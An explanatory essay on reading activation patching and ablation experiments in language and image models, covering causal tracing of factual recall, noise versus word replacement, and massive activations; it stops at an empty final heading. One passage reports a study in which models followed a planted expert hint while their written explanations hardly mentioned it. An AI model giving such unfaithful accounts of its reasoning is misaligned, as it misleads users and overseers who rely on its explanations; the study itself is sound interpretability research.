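# Does a model use what a component carries, or does it only break when the component is disturbed? Reading activation patching and corruption experiments

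## What a patching or corruption experiment measures

Activation patching is a way to find which parts of a neural network matter for a given output. A researcher runs the network on some input, overwrites the value produced by one internal part, lets the rest of the computation continue, and compares the new output with the old one. Related experiments delete the part by replacing its value with zeros, or corrupt it with random noise. These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Most of this work concerns language models, which predict the next word or word fragment (a token) of a text.

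When overwriting a component makes a model's output worse, the model may have been using the information the component carried, which is what researchers often conclude. The output can also get worse because the overwriting disrupted a computation that didn't use that information.

### How a transformer adds up its parts

Nearly all the language models in question are transformers, which keep one vector for each token of the text. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still study often, each vector is a list of 768 numbers. The vector starts as an embedding, a fixed set of numbers for that token. Each layer then has attention heads, which bring in information from other token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Both compute something from the current vector and add the result to it.

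The running total at each position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it out as a sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the embedding, and the other terms are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP in each layer up to layer ℓ. After the last layer, the model multiplies the total by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

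Here, a component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on: an attention head, an MLP layer, a single number, a direction in the vector space, or the whole vector at one position. Its activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can replace one component's term without changing the terms already in the total. Later components then take the altered total as input, so the edit affects the output both directly, through the changed term, and indirectly, through changes in what the later components compute.

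The sum leaves out one step: the network normalises the vector before a component reads it. For a fixed input, as Barez and colleagues explain, most of this amounts to multiplying by a single scaling factor, which reweights the contributions of all components. Deleting a large term changes that factor. So deleting a component can change the answer by rescaling every other contribution, even if the component's output is the same on every prompt and therefore gives later layers no information about the prompt.

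### The experiment and its two directions

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain the procedure with an example of factual recall, asking which parts of a model are responsible for completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the detail under study, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
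3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" have moved.
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

The donor is the run that supplies the replacement. The clean run is the run on the original prompt. In the corrupted run, the researcher has changed the prompt or added noise so that the model no longer gives the original answer.

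The steps above put a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether this breaks the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and it tests whether the activation is necessary. Denoising instead puts a clean activation into a corrupted run and tests whether that activation alone is sufficient to restore the answer.

Restoring a component in a corrupted run and corrupting it in a clean run can give different results. Suppose a component C produces the right answer only when both A and B give it the right input. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run has no effect, since B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks the answer. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone succeeds, and corrupting A alone has no effect because B still works. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this for an idealised model,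 comparing patching with deletion from the weights. It shows that the two effects depend on different quantities and that neither bounds the other without further assumptions. Finding no damage therefore proves little, especially since later components often adjust to a deletion and preserve part of the behaviour, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes.

In denoising, patching a late component can restore the whole answer even if earlier components computed it, because the late component had already received their results in the clean run.

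### The logit difference

Researchers mostly measure the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, here "Rome" minus "Paris". A difference of d makes the correct answer e^d times as likely as the wrong one, so 2 means odds of about 7 to 1 in favour, 0 means even odds, and −3 means about 20 to 1 against.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* gives reasons for preferring the logit difference to the alternatives. Accuracy changes only when the top answer changes, so it misses large shifts that don't reach that threshold. Probability is exponential in the logits and exaggerates changes near the threshold. The log-probability of the right answer cannot control for a patch that raises the logits of both the right and wrong answers. Subtracting the wrong answer's logit from the right answer's cancels that shared rise. The difference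 is also close to a linear function of the residual stream, which suits a network whose components add their outputs to that stream.

To compare experiments, researchers often put the result on a scale from 0 to 1. The version in Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, is

ρ = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the logit difference in that run. A value near 1 means that the patch recovered nearly all of the clean behaviour, and a value near 0 that it recovered almost none. The scale has a trap in it. Say the clean run scores +2 and the corrupted run, with the answers reversed, scores −2. A patch that simply wrecks the output, leaving the model indifferent between the two answers, scores 0, and the formula gives ρ = (0 + 2)/(2 + 2) = 0.5. On paper the patch has recovered half of the behaviour. It has contributed no information about the right answer.

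### What goes in the activation's place

The simplest replacement is zero, but nothing in training makes zero a neutral state for a component, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it an arbitrary value. Every component reads from the same stream, so zeroing one that has no bearing on the task can push later ones that do matter off-distribution, into states unlike those they reach on ordinary inputs. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zeroing is the more aggressive method. In its experiments, which cut a model down to the parts needed for one task, zeroing required keeping more components to maintain good performance.

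Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over many inputs. The average keeps what the inputs have in common and drops what distinguishes them, so this usually disrupts the model less than setting the activation to zero. But the average can still be unlike any activation the component normally produces. For example, if the activations lie on a ring, their average lies in the empty middle.

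A researcher can also produce a corrupted run without writing a second prompt, by adding random noise to the activation or to the embeddings of some words in the prompt. The original value is still part of the sum, so noise blurs the information without removing it, and the result depends heavily on how strong the noise is. Using noise instead of replacing words in the prompt can also change which components look important.

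A donor activation is one the model produced on another prompt. Researchers also call the patch resample ablation when the donor prompt is random, and an interchange intervention when they choose the prompt to test a hypothesis. The donor prompt determines which information the patch changes. For example, "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the kind of question, while an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt changes the language but keeps the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend donors over zeros and means mainly because donors let researchers choose which information to change, and also because they tend to take the model less far off-distribution.

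Patching can still move a model's internal states away from those it produces naturally. A donor activation may be ordinary in its own run but fit badly with the rest of the run that receives it. When the researcher transplants only part of a vector, the resulting vector can itself be unlike anything the model produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a disc in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural activations of some class lie within distance r of the origin, including two at (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other can give (r, r), which is outside the disc at a distance of r√2. They also measured three common methods in real models and found that each moved the internal states measurably away from the natural ones. They add that this does not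 by itself make the methods' conclusions wrong, since later layers ignore some departures completely.

### From damage to use

The usual argument from such an experiment has three lines:

- If the model used this content, damaging the component would damage the output.
- Damaging the component damaged the output.
- So the model used this content.

Logicians call this affirming the consequent, and it is invalid because other things can make the second line true. The first line doesn't always hold either, as the case of A or B shows, but that is a separate problem. We can repair the argument by making it probabilistic. Damage is then evidence of use to the extent that damage would have been less likely without use. That difference in likelihood has to be measured, and an experiment with a single replacement does not measure it.

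According to *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), researchers often zero a head, see performance drop, and take the drop as evidence that the head is responsible for some computation. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined how ten interpretability papers justify causal claims. None had a section stating the assumptions under which its experiments would identify a cause, and eight wholly or partly substituted a good test score for such a statement. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification." They picked the ten papers by hand and one person coded them, so the figures do not show how common the practice is in the field. In a second audit, of 30 papers, two coders working from abstracts and publication details again found no such section, though they often disagreed about what counts as a partial statement.

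One assumption Lin and Liu list for patching is that the replacement does not activate a dormant parallel computation. If it does, the network would produce the expected output by a route it does not normally take, and the experiment would be misleading even if its result matched the prediction.

Disturbing a component can harm a model even when the harm doesn't come from lost content. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested for this in a family of image classifiers. They replaced the output of one block at a time with its mean and calculated the resulting change to the residual stream. Then they applied the same change with its entries shuffled. The shuffled version had the same size and entered at the same place, but was unrelated to what the block had computed. On 50,000 images, the two versions did almost the same harm.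 Averaged over the blocks of the smallest model, the difference in accuracy lay between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points.

That near-equality is partly due to the small effect of removing a single block of this model, which did only 0.34 points of damage on average and left little room for a difference. But the same test on DeiT-Small, an older image classifier, found blocks whose actual removal did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled version, so the test can detect lost content where there is some. In the first model, ranking blocks by the damage their removal causes would mostly have ranked positions in the network by how fragile they are.

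### Reliance on content and sensitivity to disruption

The content of an activation is the information it carries about the input, in the sense that inputs that differ in some respect produce different activations. An output relies on that content if it follows the value the component carries. Replacing the activation with one that carries a different value then changes the answer to match that value, while a replacement with the same value leaves the answer unchanged. An output is sensitive to disruption if disturbing the component makes the output worse, regardless of which value is put in.

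Two prompts have the "same value" if they match on the property being tested. If we are testing whether a component carries the city, two prompts about different landmarks in Rome have the same value, even though their activations will differ in many other ways. The two readings then predict different results.

| Replacement | Reliance on content predicts | Sensitivity to disruption predicts |
|---|---|---|
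| Donor with the same value | The answer stays | As much damage as any donor equally far from the original activation would do |
| Donor with another value | The answer moves to the one the donor's value predicts | The same damage as from a same-value donor, and no particular new answer |
| Mean | The preference for the right answer fades, because the average does not distinguish between inputs | Little damage if the average is close to ordinary activations |
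| Zero | The preference fades, unless zero happens to stand for one of the values | More damage the further zero lies from ordinary activations |

Zero can lower the score under both readings, and so can the mean. The comparison that separates them best is between the two donors.

To illustrate the difference, take a toy model that must choose between two answers. Let a be +1 when the first is right and −1 when the second is right, with each equally often right. The margin is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, and h is whatever value stands in the component's place.

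Component P outputs 5 on every prompt. Later parts of the model work properly only when they receive that 5, and the margin is 2 − |h − 5|. Component Q outputs a, which varies with the right answer, and the margin is 2ha.

| Margin after each replacement | Clean run | Zero | Mean | Donor, same answer | Donor, other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, always 5 | 2 | −3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Q, +1 or −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

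Zero ablation lowers the margin by five points for P and only two for Q, but P cannot store the answer, because its output is 5 whatever the answer is. A researcher who deletes components one by one and ranks them by damage will put P first and may wrongly conclude that it stores the answer. Patching in donor activations shows the difference. It has no effect on P, because every donor supplies another 5. For Q, a donor with the other answer changes the margin from 2 to −2, and the model then prefers the donor run's answer.

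Averaging logit differences over many draws of noise can also hide damage. Suppose we add 3 or −3 to the activation with equal probability. P's value becomes 8 or 2, and the margin is −1 both times. Q's margin becomes 8 or −4, which averages to 2, the same as the clean margin. The average therefore shows damage at P and none at Q, although the model with a noisy Q gets half of its answers wrong.

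One component can have both properties. Suppose R outputs two numbers, 5 and a, and the margin depends on the first as it does for P and on the second as it does for Q. The margin is then 2 times a times the second number, minus the distance of the first number from 5. The clean margin is 2. It becomes −5 when R is set to zero, 0 when R is replaced by its mean, 2 with a same-answer donor and −2 with an other-answer donor. The margin does depend on the content, but losing the content accounts for only 2 of the 7 points lost when R is set to zero. The other 5 come from moving the first number away from 5. A component can also have neither property. If nothing later in the model reads its output, every replacement leaves the margin at 2, even when the activation carries the answer perfectly.

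Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, make much the same distinction for real models. A component may matter because it transports content that the task needs, or because it serves as a substrate, something the rest of the computation runs badly without. They criticize the standard methods for giving each component a single importance score that mixes the two roles.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, estimate how much of the damage in a typical experiment comes from lost information. They distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the input, from spoofing, in which the replacement inserts information of its own. That information either makes the model treat the prompt as a different prompt or contradicts the rest of the run so badly that later activations stop making sense. To keep spoofing small, they replace the component with the same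 constant on every input, choosing the constant that does the least damage. A constant carries no information about any particular input, so this removes everything the component contributed about the input. Damage beyond this minimum must come from the choice of replacement. In the toy example, the best constant for P is 5, which causes no damage, while Q loses its 2 points even with the best constant.

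One experiment used GPT-2 small and sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as using a random donor. So most of the damage measured by each of these three standard methods came from something other than missing information.

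When the replacement comes from a random donor, the excess loss over the best constant may not all be disruption, because the donor brings in content from another prompt. If later components read that content, the output changes because the model relies on what the component carries. For example, Q loses 4 points with an other-answer donor but only 2 with the mean. The excess can therefore reflect either use or breakage, and distinguishing them requires checking what the answer changed to, as well as the size of the loss.

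### What rests on the difference

Claims about where a model stores its knowledge depend on this distinction. If restoring one layer's activations brings "Rome" back, researchers may conclude that the layer stores the fact, and may then rewrite the layer to change the fact. Editing a layer like P would be useless, even though deleting it would give a strong signal. Engineers also use these scores to decide what to remove when they shrink models, and Kousar and Zia point out that a score that reflects position more than content can lead them to remove the wrong components.

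The other large group of claims is about reasoning. Some models work through a problem in hidden vectors, with no written steps to check. If overwriting those vectors lowers accuracy, they may have held intermediate results, or the model may just perform badly with unfamiliar numbers in those positions, even if the vectors never held anything relevant to the problem.

A similar doubt applies to a model's explanations of its own answers. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave language models multiple-choice questions with a hint, a sentence claiming that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. In three models the hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' explanations hardly ever mentioned the expert. He then tested whether the computation that wrote the explanation still used the hint. In one model he found a direction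 in the activations that predicted the hinted option very well, and intervening along it shifted the explanation more than any other intervention in the study. That shift alone does not show that the computation used the hint, though it would usually be taken as proof. A second direction, fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels so that it carried no information about which option the hint had named, reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect.

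## Factual recall: noise against replaced words as the corruption

The best-known claim about where a language model stores facts comes from causal tracing, a patching method that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They studied GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, which completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In their corrupted run, they obscured the subject, "The Space Needle", with random noise. A year later, other researchers replaced the subject with a different real one instead and got different results.

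### Three runs with a noised subject

Causal tracing restores clean activations in a corrupted run:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save all its activations.
2. Run it again after adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens.
3. Repeat the noised run, but overwrite the vector at one token and layer with the saved clean one, and let the later layers continue from there.

The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. Variances add, so about nine-tenths of the variance in a noised embedding is noise. If o is the correct answer, the two quantities of interest are

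total effect = P_clean(o) − P_noised(o)

indirect effect = P_restored(o) − P_noised(o)

Meng and colleagues averaged both over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right. The correct answer had a probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the noised run, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Their discovery was that restoring one vector at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also worked, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from them.

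They then restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6. They proposed that MLPs in the early-to-middle layers retrieve stored information about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

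Another experiment supports a role for the MLPs. When the researchers restored an early vector but froze the later MLP outputs at that token to their noised values, the restoration lost its effect. The clean vector apparently has to pass through those MLPs to help. But the noised outputs may also have done damage themselves.

The tracing results held under several changes to the noise, including matching it to the mean and covariance of real embeddings, and adding it to the word after the subject as well as to the subject itself. But all of these variants used noise, and none replaced words.

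### Another real subject in its place

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with what they call symmetric token replacement, which changes, for example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". They assembled 145 pairs of prompts from the earlier study's data. The prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens but different answers, and they used each in turn as the clean and the corrupted prompt. In GPT-2 XL, they restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at the last subject token.

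With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16. With replaced subjects the peak hardly stood out, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak under noise was two to five times higher. (They set aside the first three layers, because GPT-2's first MLP layer strongly affects the output on any task.)

Part of the original sharpness also came from restoring several layers together. With noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, Zhang and Nanda found that restoring windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the same layers' separate effects. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or restoring a wide window may keep corrupted information from re-entering between layers. A high score for a window therefore doesn't show that any one layer in it holds the fact.

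The results supported the claim about position better than the claim about layers. When the subject was replaced, the effect at the last subject token, summed over layers, was 4.33 times the effect at the subject's middle tokens measured by probability, and 1.22 times measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. The last token therefore had the larger effect on both measures with replaced words, but only on probability with noise.

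### Returning a fact or repairing a computation

Restoring a clean activation in a noised run can raise the score in two ways. It can return the missing information about the subject, or it can bring the inputs to later layers closer to their normal distribution after the noise has pushed them away from it. The second effect would raise the score even if the activation were the same for every subject.

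Putting the toy components P and Q in one model shows how the two corruptions differ. P always outputs 5, and Q outputs a, which is +1 or −1 depending on which of two answers is right. Let the margin be 2aq − |p − 5|, where p and q are the values used for the outputs of P and Q. The clean margin is then 2. Replacing the subject with one that has the other answer changes Q's output to −a and leaves P's at 5, so the margin becomes −2. Suppose noise instead changes P's output to 8 and Q's to 0. The margin is then −3.

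| Change in margin | Patch P | Patch Q |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject, clean activation restored | 0 | +4 |
| Noised subject, clean activation restored | +3 | +2 |
| Noised subject, activation from a fact with the other answer | +3 | −2 |

Under noise, P looks like the better candidate for where the fact is stored, although it carries nothing about any fact. Under word replacement it scores zero, because its value is the same in both runs. Researchers who want to keep the noise can patch in a clean activation from a different fact as a control, as in the last row. If that helps as much as one from the correct fact, the patch is repairing damage from the noise.

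In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) ran this control on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. They noised the subject at the same three standard deviations and then restored one expert's contribution at the end of the prompt. In Qwen3, restoring an expert in layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.463 on average. Patching in the same expert's contribution from an unrelated fact changed it by −0.032. General repair should have raised it in both cases, so the output does seem to depend on what the expert carries about the fact.

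The right answer never became the model's top prediction in these tests, and restoring the whole layer raised the logit difference by 0.901, about twice as much as restoring the expert alone. The control also concerns a late layer at the end of the prompt, so it doesn't establish how much of the effect at GPT-2 XL's early MLP site was repair.

### Evidence that noise disturbs the computation

Zhang and Nanda looked for direct signs of disturbance in the indirect object identification task, in which GPT-2 small is given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should complete it with "Mary". Earlier research had identified many of the attention heads involved. Name mover heads attend to a name and copy it to the output, and S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to the name that occurs twice.

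The experiment corrupted the second "John", either by adding noise or by changing it to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. On clean prompts, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. When the name was replaced, the name movers behaved as before, but with the two names' roles exchanged. When noise was added, they split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other.

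An intact mechanism might also split its attention between the two names if it lacked information about which one is repeated. Zhang and Nanda found better evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism when they restored the S-inhibition heads. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, this brought the logit difference to 1.04 with the replaced name but only 0.49 with noise. If noise had removed only the information that these heads carry, restoring them should have been enough in both cases. They call their evidence tentative, and suspect that the noise also sends corrupted information into the name movers by other routes.

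Noise here made useful components look *less* important, because the later heads couldn't properly use what the researchers restored, so noise doesn't always inflate a result. In addition and subtraction with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, replacing the two numbers with other numbers concentrated the effect in particular MLP layers up to four times as sharply as noise did, the reverse of the pattern in factual recall. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement wherever suitable words exist, but they do not claim that the noise results on factual recall are illusory.

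### What replaced words leave out

Replacing the subject doesn't change the rest of the prompt or anything the two subjects have in common, so patching can't find the components that process this shared information. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of changing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" to "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can reveal components that distinguish the two people, but it will miss those that detect that the subject is a political leader or that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing in both runs.

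Some of the two-to-fivefold gap in GPT-2 XL may be repair, but the two curves don't show how much. Noise hides both that the Eiffel Tower is a landmark and which landmark it is, and restoring an MLP output may return both pieces of information. A model can genuinely rely on either. When the subject is replaced instead, the new subject also supplies evidence for a different answer, which restoring one window of layers may not outweigh. Measuring how much of the gap is repair would require noised runs with donors from other facts, including facts about the same kind of subject.

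Noise can also be too weak. Meng and colleagues found that with noise of one standard deviation instead of three, the total effect became too small to trace. A researcher has to add enough noise to break the answer, but more noise is more likely to disturb the computation.

Papers still differ in which corruption they use. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same three-standard-deviation noise to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and again finds an early MLP site at the last subject token. Knocking out MLPs pointed to the same layers, but that is a different kind of disruption. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies a transformer that finds formulas to fit data, uses averages and related tokens on the ground that zeros and noise take the model off-distribution. Li and Janson use their least-damaging constant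 in causal tracing and report that it identifies important components better than earlier methods do.

In any case, the location originally found for factual recall may not be the same in every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that in models based on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers contributes more to factual recall than the MLPs do.

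### Effects that depend on the rest of the run

The size of a corruption matters even when both prompts are ordinary text. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show this by comparing four runs: all clean, all corrupted, only component M clean, and only M corrupted. Writing Y for the output score in each, they define the interaction as

INT = Y(all clean) − Y(only M clean) − Y(only M corrupted) + Y(all corrupted)

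The damage from corrupting M in a clean run therefore equals the gain from restoring M in a corrupted run, plus INT. INT measures how much M's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model.

They prove that the size of INT is at most the product of how far the corruption moves M's output, how far it moves the signals that bypass M, and how sharply the later computation curves between the four runs. If the later layers only add the two contributions, INT is zero however far the corruption moves either one.

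In GPT-2 small, they ranked all attention heads twice, once by the damage from corrupting each head and once by the gain from restoring it. The rank correlation was 0.996 on a task where the two prompts differ by one word, singular in one and plural in the other. On indirect object identification, it was 0.919 when they swapped the names already in the sentence and 0.509 when they replaced them with three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell to 0.15. Restoring one name mover head in GPT-2 small raised the logit difference by 2.575 points, but corrupting it lowered the difference by only 0.294.

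A closer donor makes the two directions agree, but it can hide components that the model uses. With the swapped names, all four induction heads, which help to detect the repeated name, drop out of the top 26 in the usual ranking by damage. One of them ranks second when the corruption uses unrelated names. A swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so these heads have much less to contribute to the difference. The Merkel and Biden problem therefore also occurs in a real model.

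Causal tracing restores clean states in a corrupted run, so its estimates don't contain INT, but they are still open to the misreading. In the toy model, the margin is the sum of one term for P and one for Q, so the interaction is exactly zero. Restoring P in the noised run still raises the margin by 3 points, even though P carries no fact. A small interaction means that M's effect would be about the same in a clean run, but the effect could still be a repair.

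### Whether a successful edit confirms the location

Meng and colleagues also tested their account by changing facts with ROME (rank-one model editing). ROME alters the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer about a subject, such as Paris for the location of the Space Needle. It worked very well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether edits work better at the layers where tracing locates a fact. For 652 facts in GPT-J, they measured how much ROME raised the probability of a new, false answer when applied at different layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success. Adding the fact's tracing effect at that layer raised this to 94.8%.

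That test was unlikely to find a connection, because ROME's average success rate was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last. But they repeated it with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more.

Hase and colleagues hold that tracing shows where the model's activations carry information about the fact, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Because layers add to a shared residual stream, an edit at one layer may override what several others contribute. The tracing and editing results are then compatible, but a successful edit is no longer independent proof of where the model stored the fact.

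Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar result for truthfulness. An earlier method had selected 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads to edit, and its edits were clearly more effective at those heads than at random ones. Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Edits at random heads were now often as effective as edits at the selected heads, and came close to the results of training across all the heads, which suggests that the earlier advantage had come largely from the choice of edit.

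### Where a signal originates and where it takes effect

Even without repair, a tracing result would not settle where information is stored, since a restored activation can carry what earlier layers computed. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find which components' own weights produce a signal by patching weights instead of activations. They take a base model and a version of it further trained to follow instructions. Keeping the input fixed, they copy one component's weights from the trained model into the base model and measure how much this moves an internal vector towards a direction associated with following the instruction.

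Copying weights helped most for components in early layers. Copying activations instead identified attention heads in the middle layers, which appear to gather the signal and pass it on, and later components that turn it into output. A head can therefore score highly in activation patching because it collects the signal that other components produced.

Applying this to facts would need two models with the same architecture, only one of which knows the fact. It would also need a control for the transplant, because transplanted weights can push an internal vector in the right direction without doing in the base model what they do in the trained one. Sun and colleagues score most of their components by that vector rather than by the text the model writes.

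## Massive activations: setting a value to zero or to its average

The toy component P, which outputs 5 on every prompt and whose deletion does great harm, has a close counterpart in real language models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few numbers in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest and hardly vary from one text to another. Setting them to zero ruins the model, but setting them to their average changes almost nothing.

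### Four numbers out of 40,000

The main example is LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. For a short sentence, the residual stream after a middle layer holds about 40,000 numbers with a median size of 0.2. At most four of them are massive, and the largest exceeds 2,000. The massive values always occur in the same two of the 4,096 entries in a token's vector, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

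Across 100 texts, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, less than 6% of the average. In the larger LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation was about 1% of the average. A median-sized value in LLaMA2-7B, by contrast, averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

The researchers overwrote the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation continue. They measured accuracy on five sets of questions and perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to choosing among five equally likely tokens.

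| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Guessing would score about 40% on these questions, so zeroing a few numbers removed all of the models' ability to answer them. The means came from a different collection of texts, so they carried no information about the test texts, yet the models did as well with them as before. Zeroing therefore does its damage by disrupting the models. If the small variations in these values carry any information about the text, the models do not need it.

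As a control, zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did not reduce performance. This control matches the number of deletions but not their size, since changing 0.2 to zero barely moves the vector. It shows that deleting four ordinary values is harmless, but only setting the massive activations to their mean separates the effect of lost content from that of disruption.

The experiment changed the values of the massive activations but not their positions. In LLaMA2-7B, the position of the first full stop depends on the text, so a massive activation there still marks where that full stop is. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has massive activations, so their position doesn't vary with the text.

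### Fixed biases and attention sinks

Massive activations matter because of how attention works. An attention head assigns a weight to each available token and computes a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. The weights must sum to 1, so even when no token has useful information for the head, the weight must go somewhere. In many heads it goes to the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

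Let C be the set of tokens with massive activations, p_i the weight on token i and v_i its value vector. The head's output is then

output = Σ_{i in C} p_i v_i + Σ_{i not in C} p_i v_i

Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B the first sum was nearly identical at every position and very similar across texts. It acts as a fixed bias that the model adds whatever the input is, like the b in y = Wx + b.

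Normalisation connects the massive activations to the sinks. Before each attention layer, the model divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. With values of 2,557 and −1,507 among 4,096 entries, the divisor is about 46, and an ordinary entry of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004. Almost no information about the token remains, so the heads receive nearly the same vector in every text. If we set the two massive values to zero and assume for simplicity that all other entries have size 0.2, the divisor falls to 0.2 and each of those entries becomes 1, more than 200 times larger than before. The heads then receive an unfamiliar vector at the position where they normally put their spare attention.

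Later experiments confirm that the identity of the first token has little to do with this. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tried every item in the vocabularies of seven models as the first token, and over 98% developed massive activations there. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that zeroing the first token's embedding, while keeping the signal for its position, preserved 99.7% of the attention it received. Unlike later tokens, the first token can attend only to itself. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that blocking a later token's attention to everything before it in Llama-2-7B, so that it too could attend only to itself, turned it into a new sink.

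Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the massive values to a single entry in the input of one early MLP layer. In LLaMA-3.2-1B it is entry 894. When they fed this layer random numbers and moved the largest one into entry 894, massive activations appeared in the output. Moving the same number into entry 0 or entry 1742 produced none. This control is well matched because the inputs differ only in where the largest number is. Mao and colleagues found such an entry in all six models they examined. They dispute a simplifying assumption in the earlier account by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, because it held approximately in only one of the six. In both accounts, though, an early layer amplifies a fixed feature of its input.

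Some sinks contribute to the output. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in image models. The first kind has a value vector close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing. With the second kind, the head adds the same substantial vector at many positions. Zeroing the value vector had little effect on the first kind and a large effect on the second. For both kinds, substituting the average sink value, or the sink value from another image, did much less damage than substituting the value of an ordinary token. So even the second kind mostly adds something that doesn't depend on the image. Near-zero sinks could be zeroed harmlessly but were disrupted by an ordinary activation, which is the opposite of what happens with massive activations.

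Replacing activations with their averages can also test a claim about what a component carries. Some image models have registers, which are extra tokens that do not correspond to any part of the image. Earlier researchers had suggested that registers collect information about the whole image. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced every register's activations in every layer with averages over 10,000 images. Classification accuracy in four models changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the models were not using the registers to carry information about particular images.

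### How far this holds in other models

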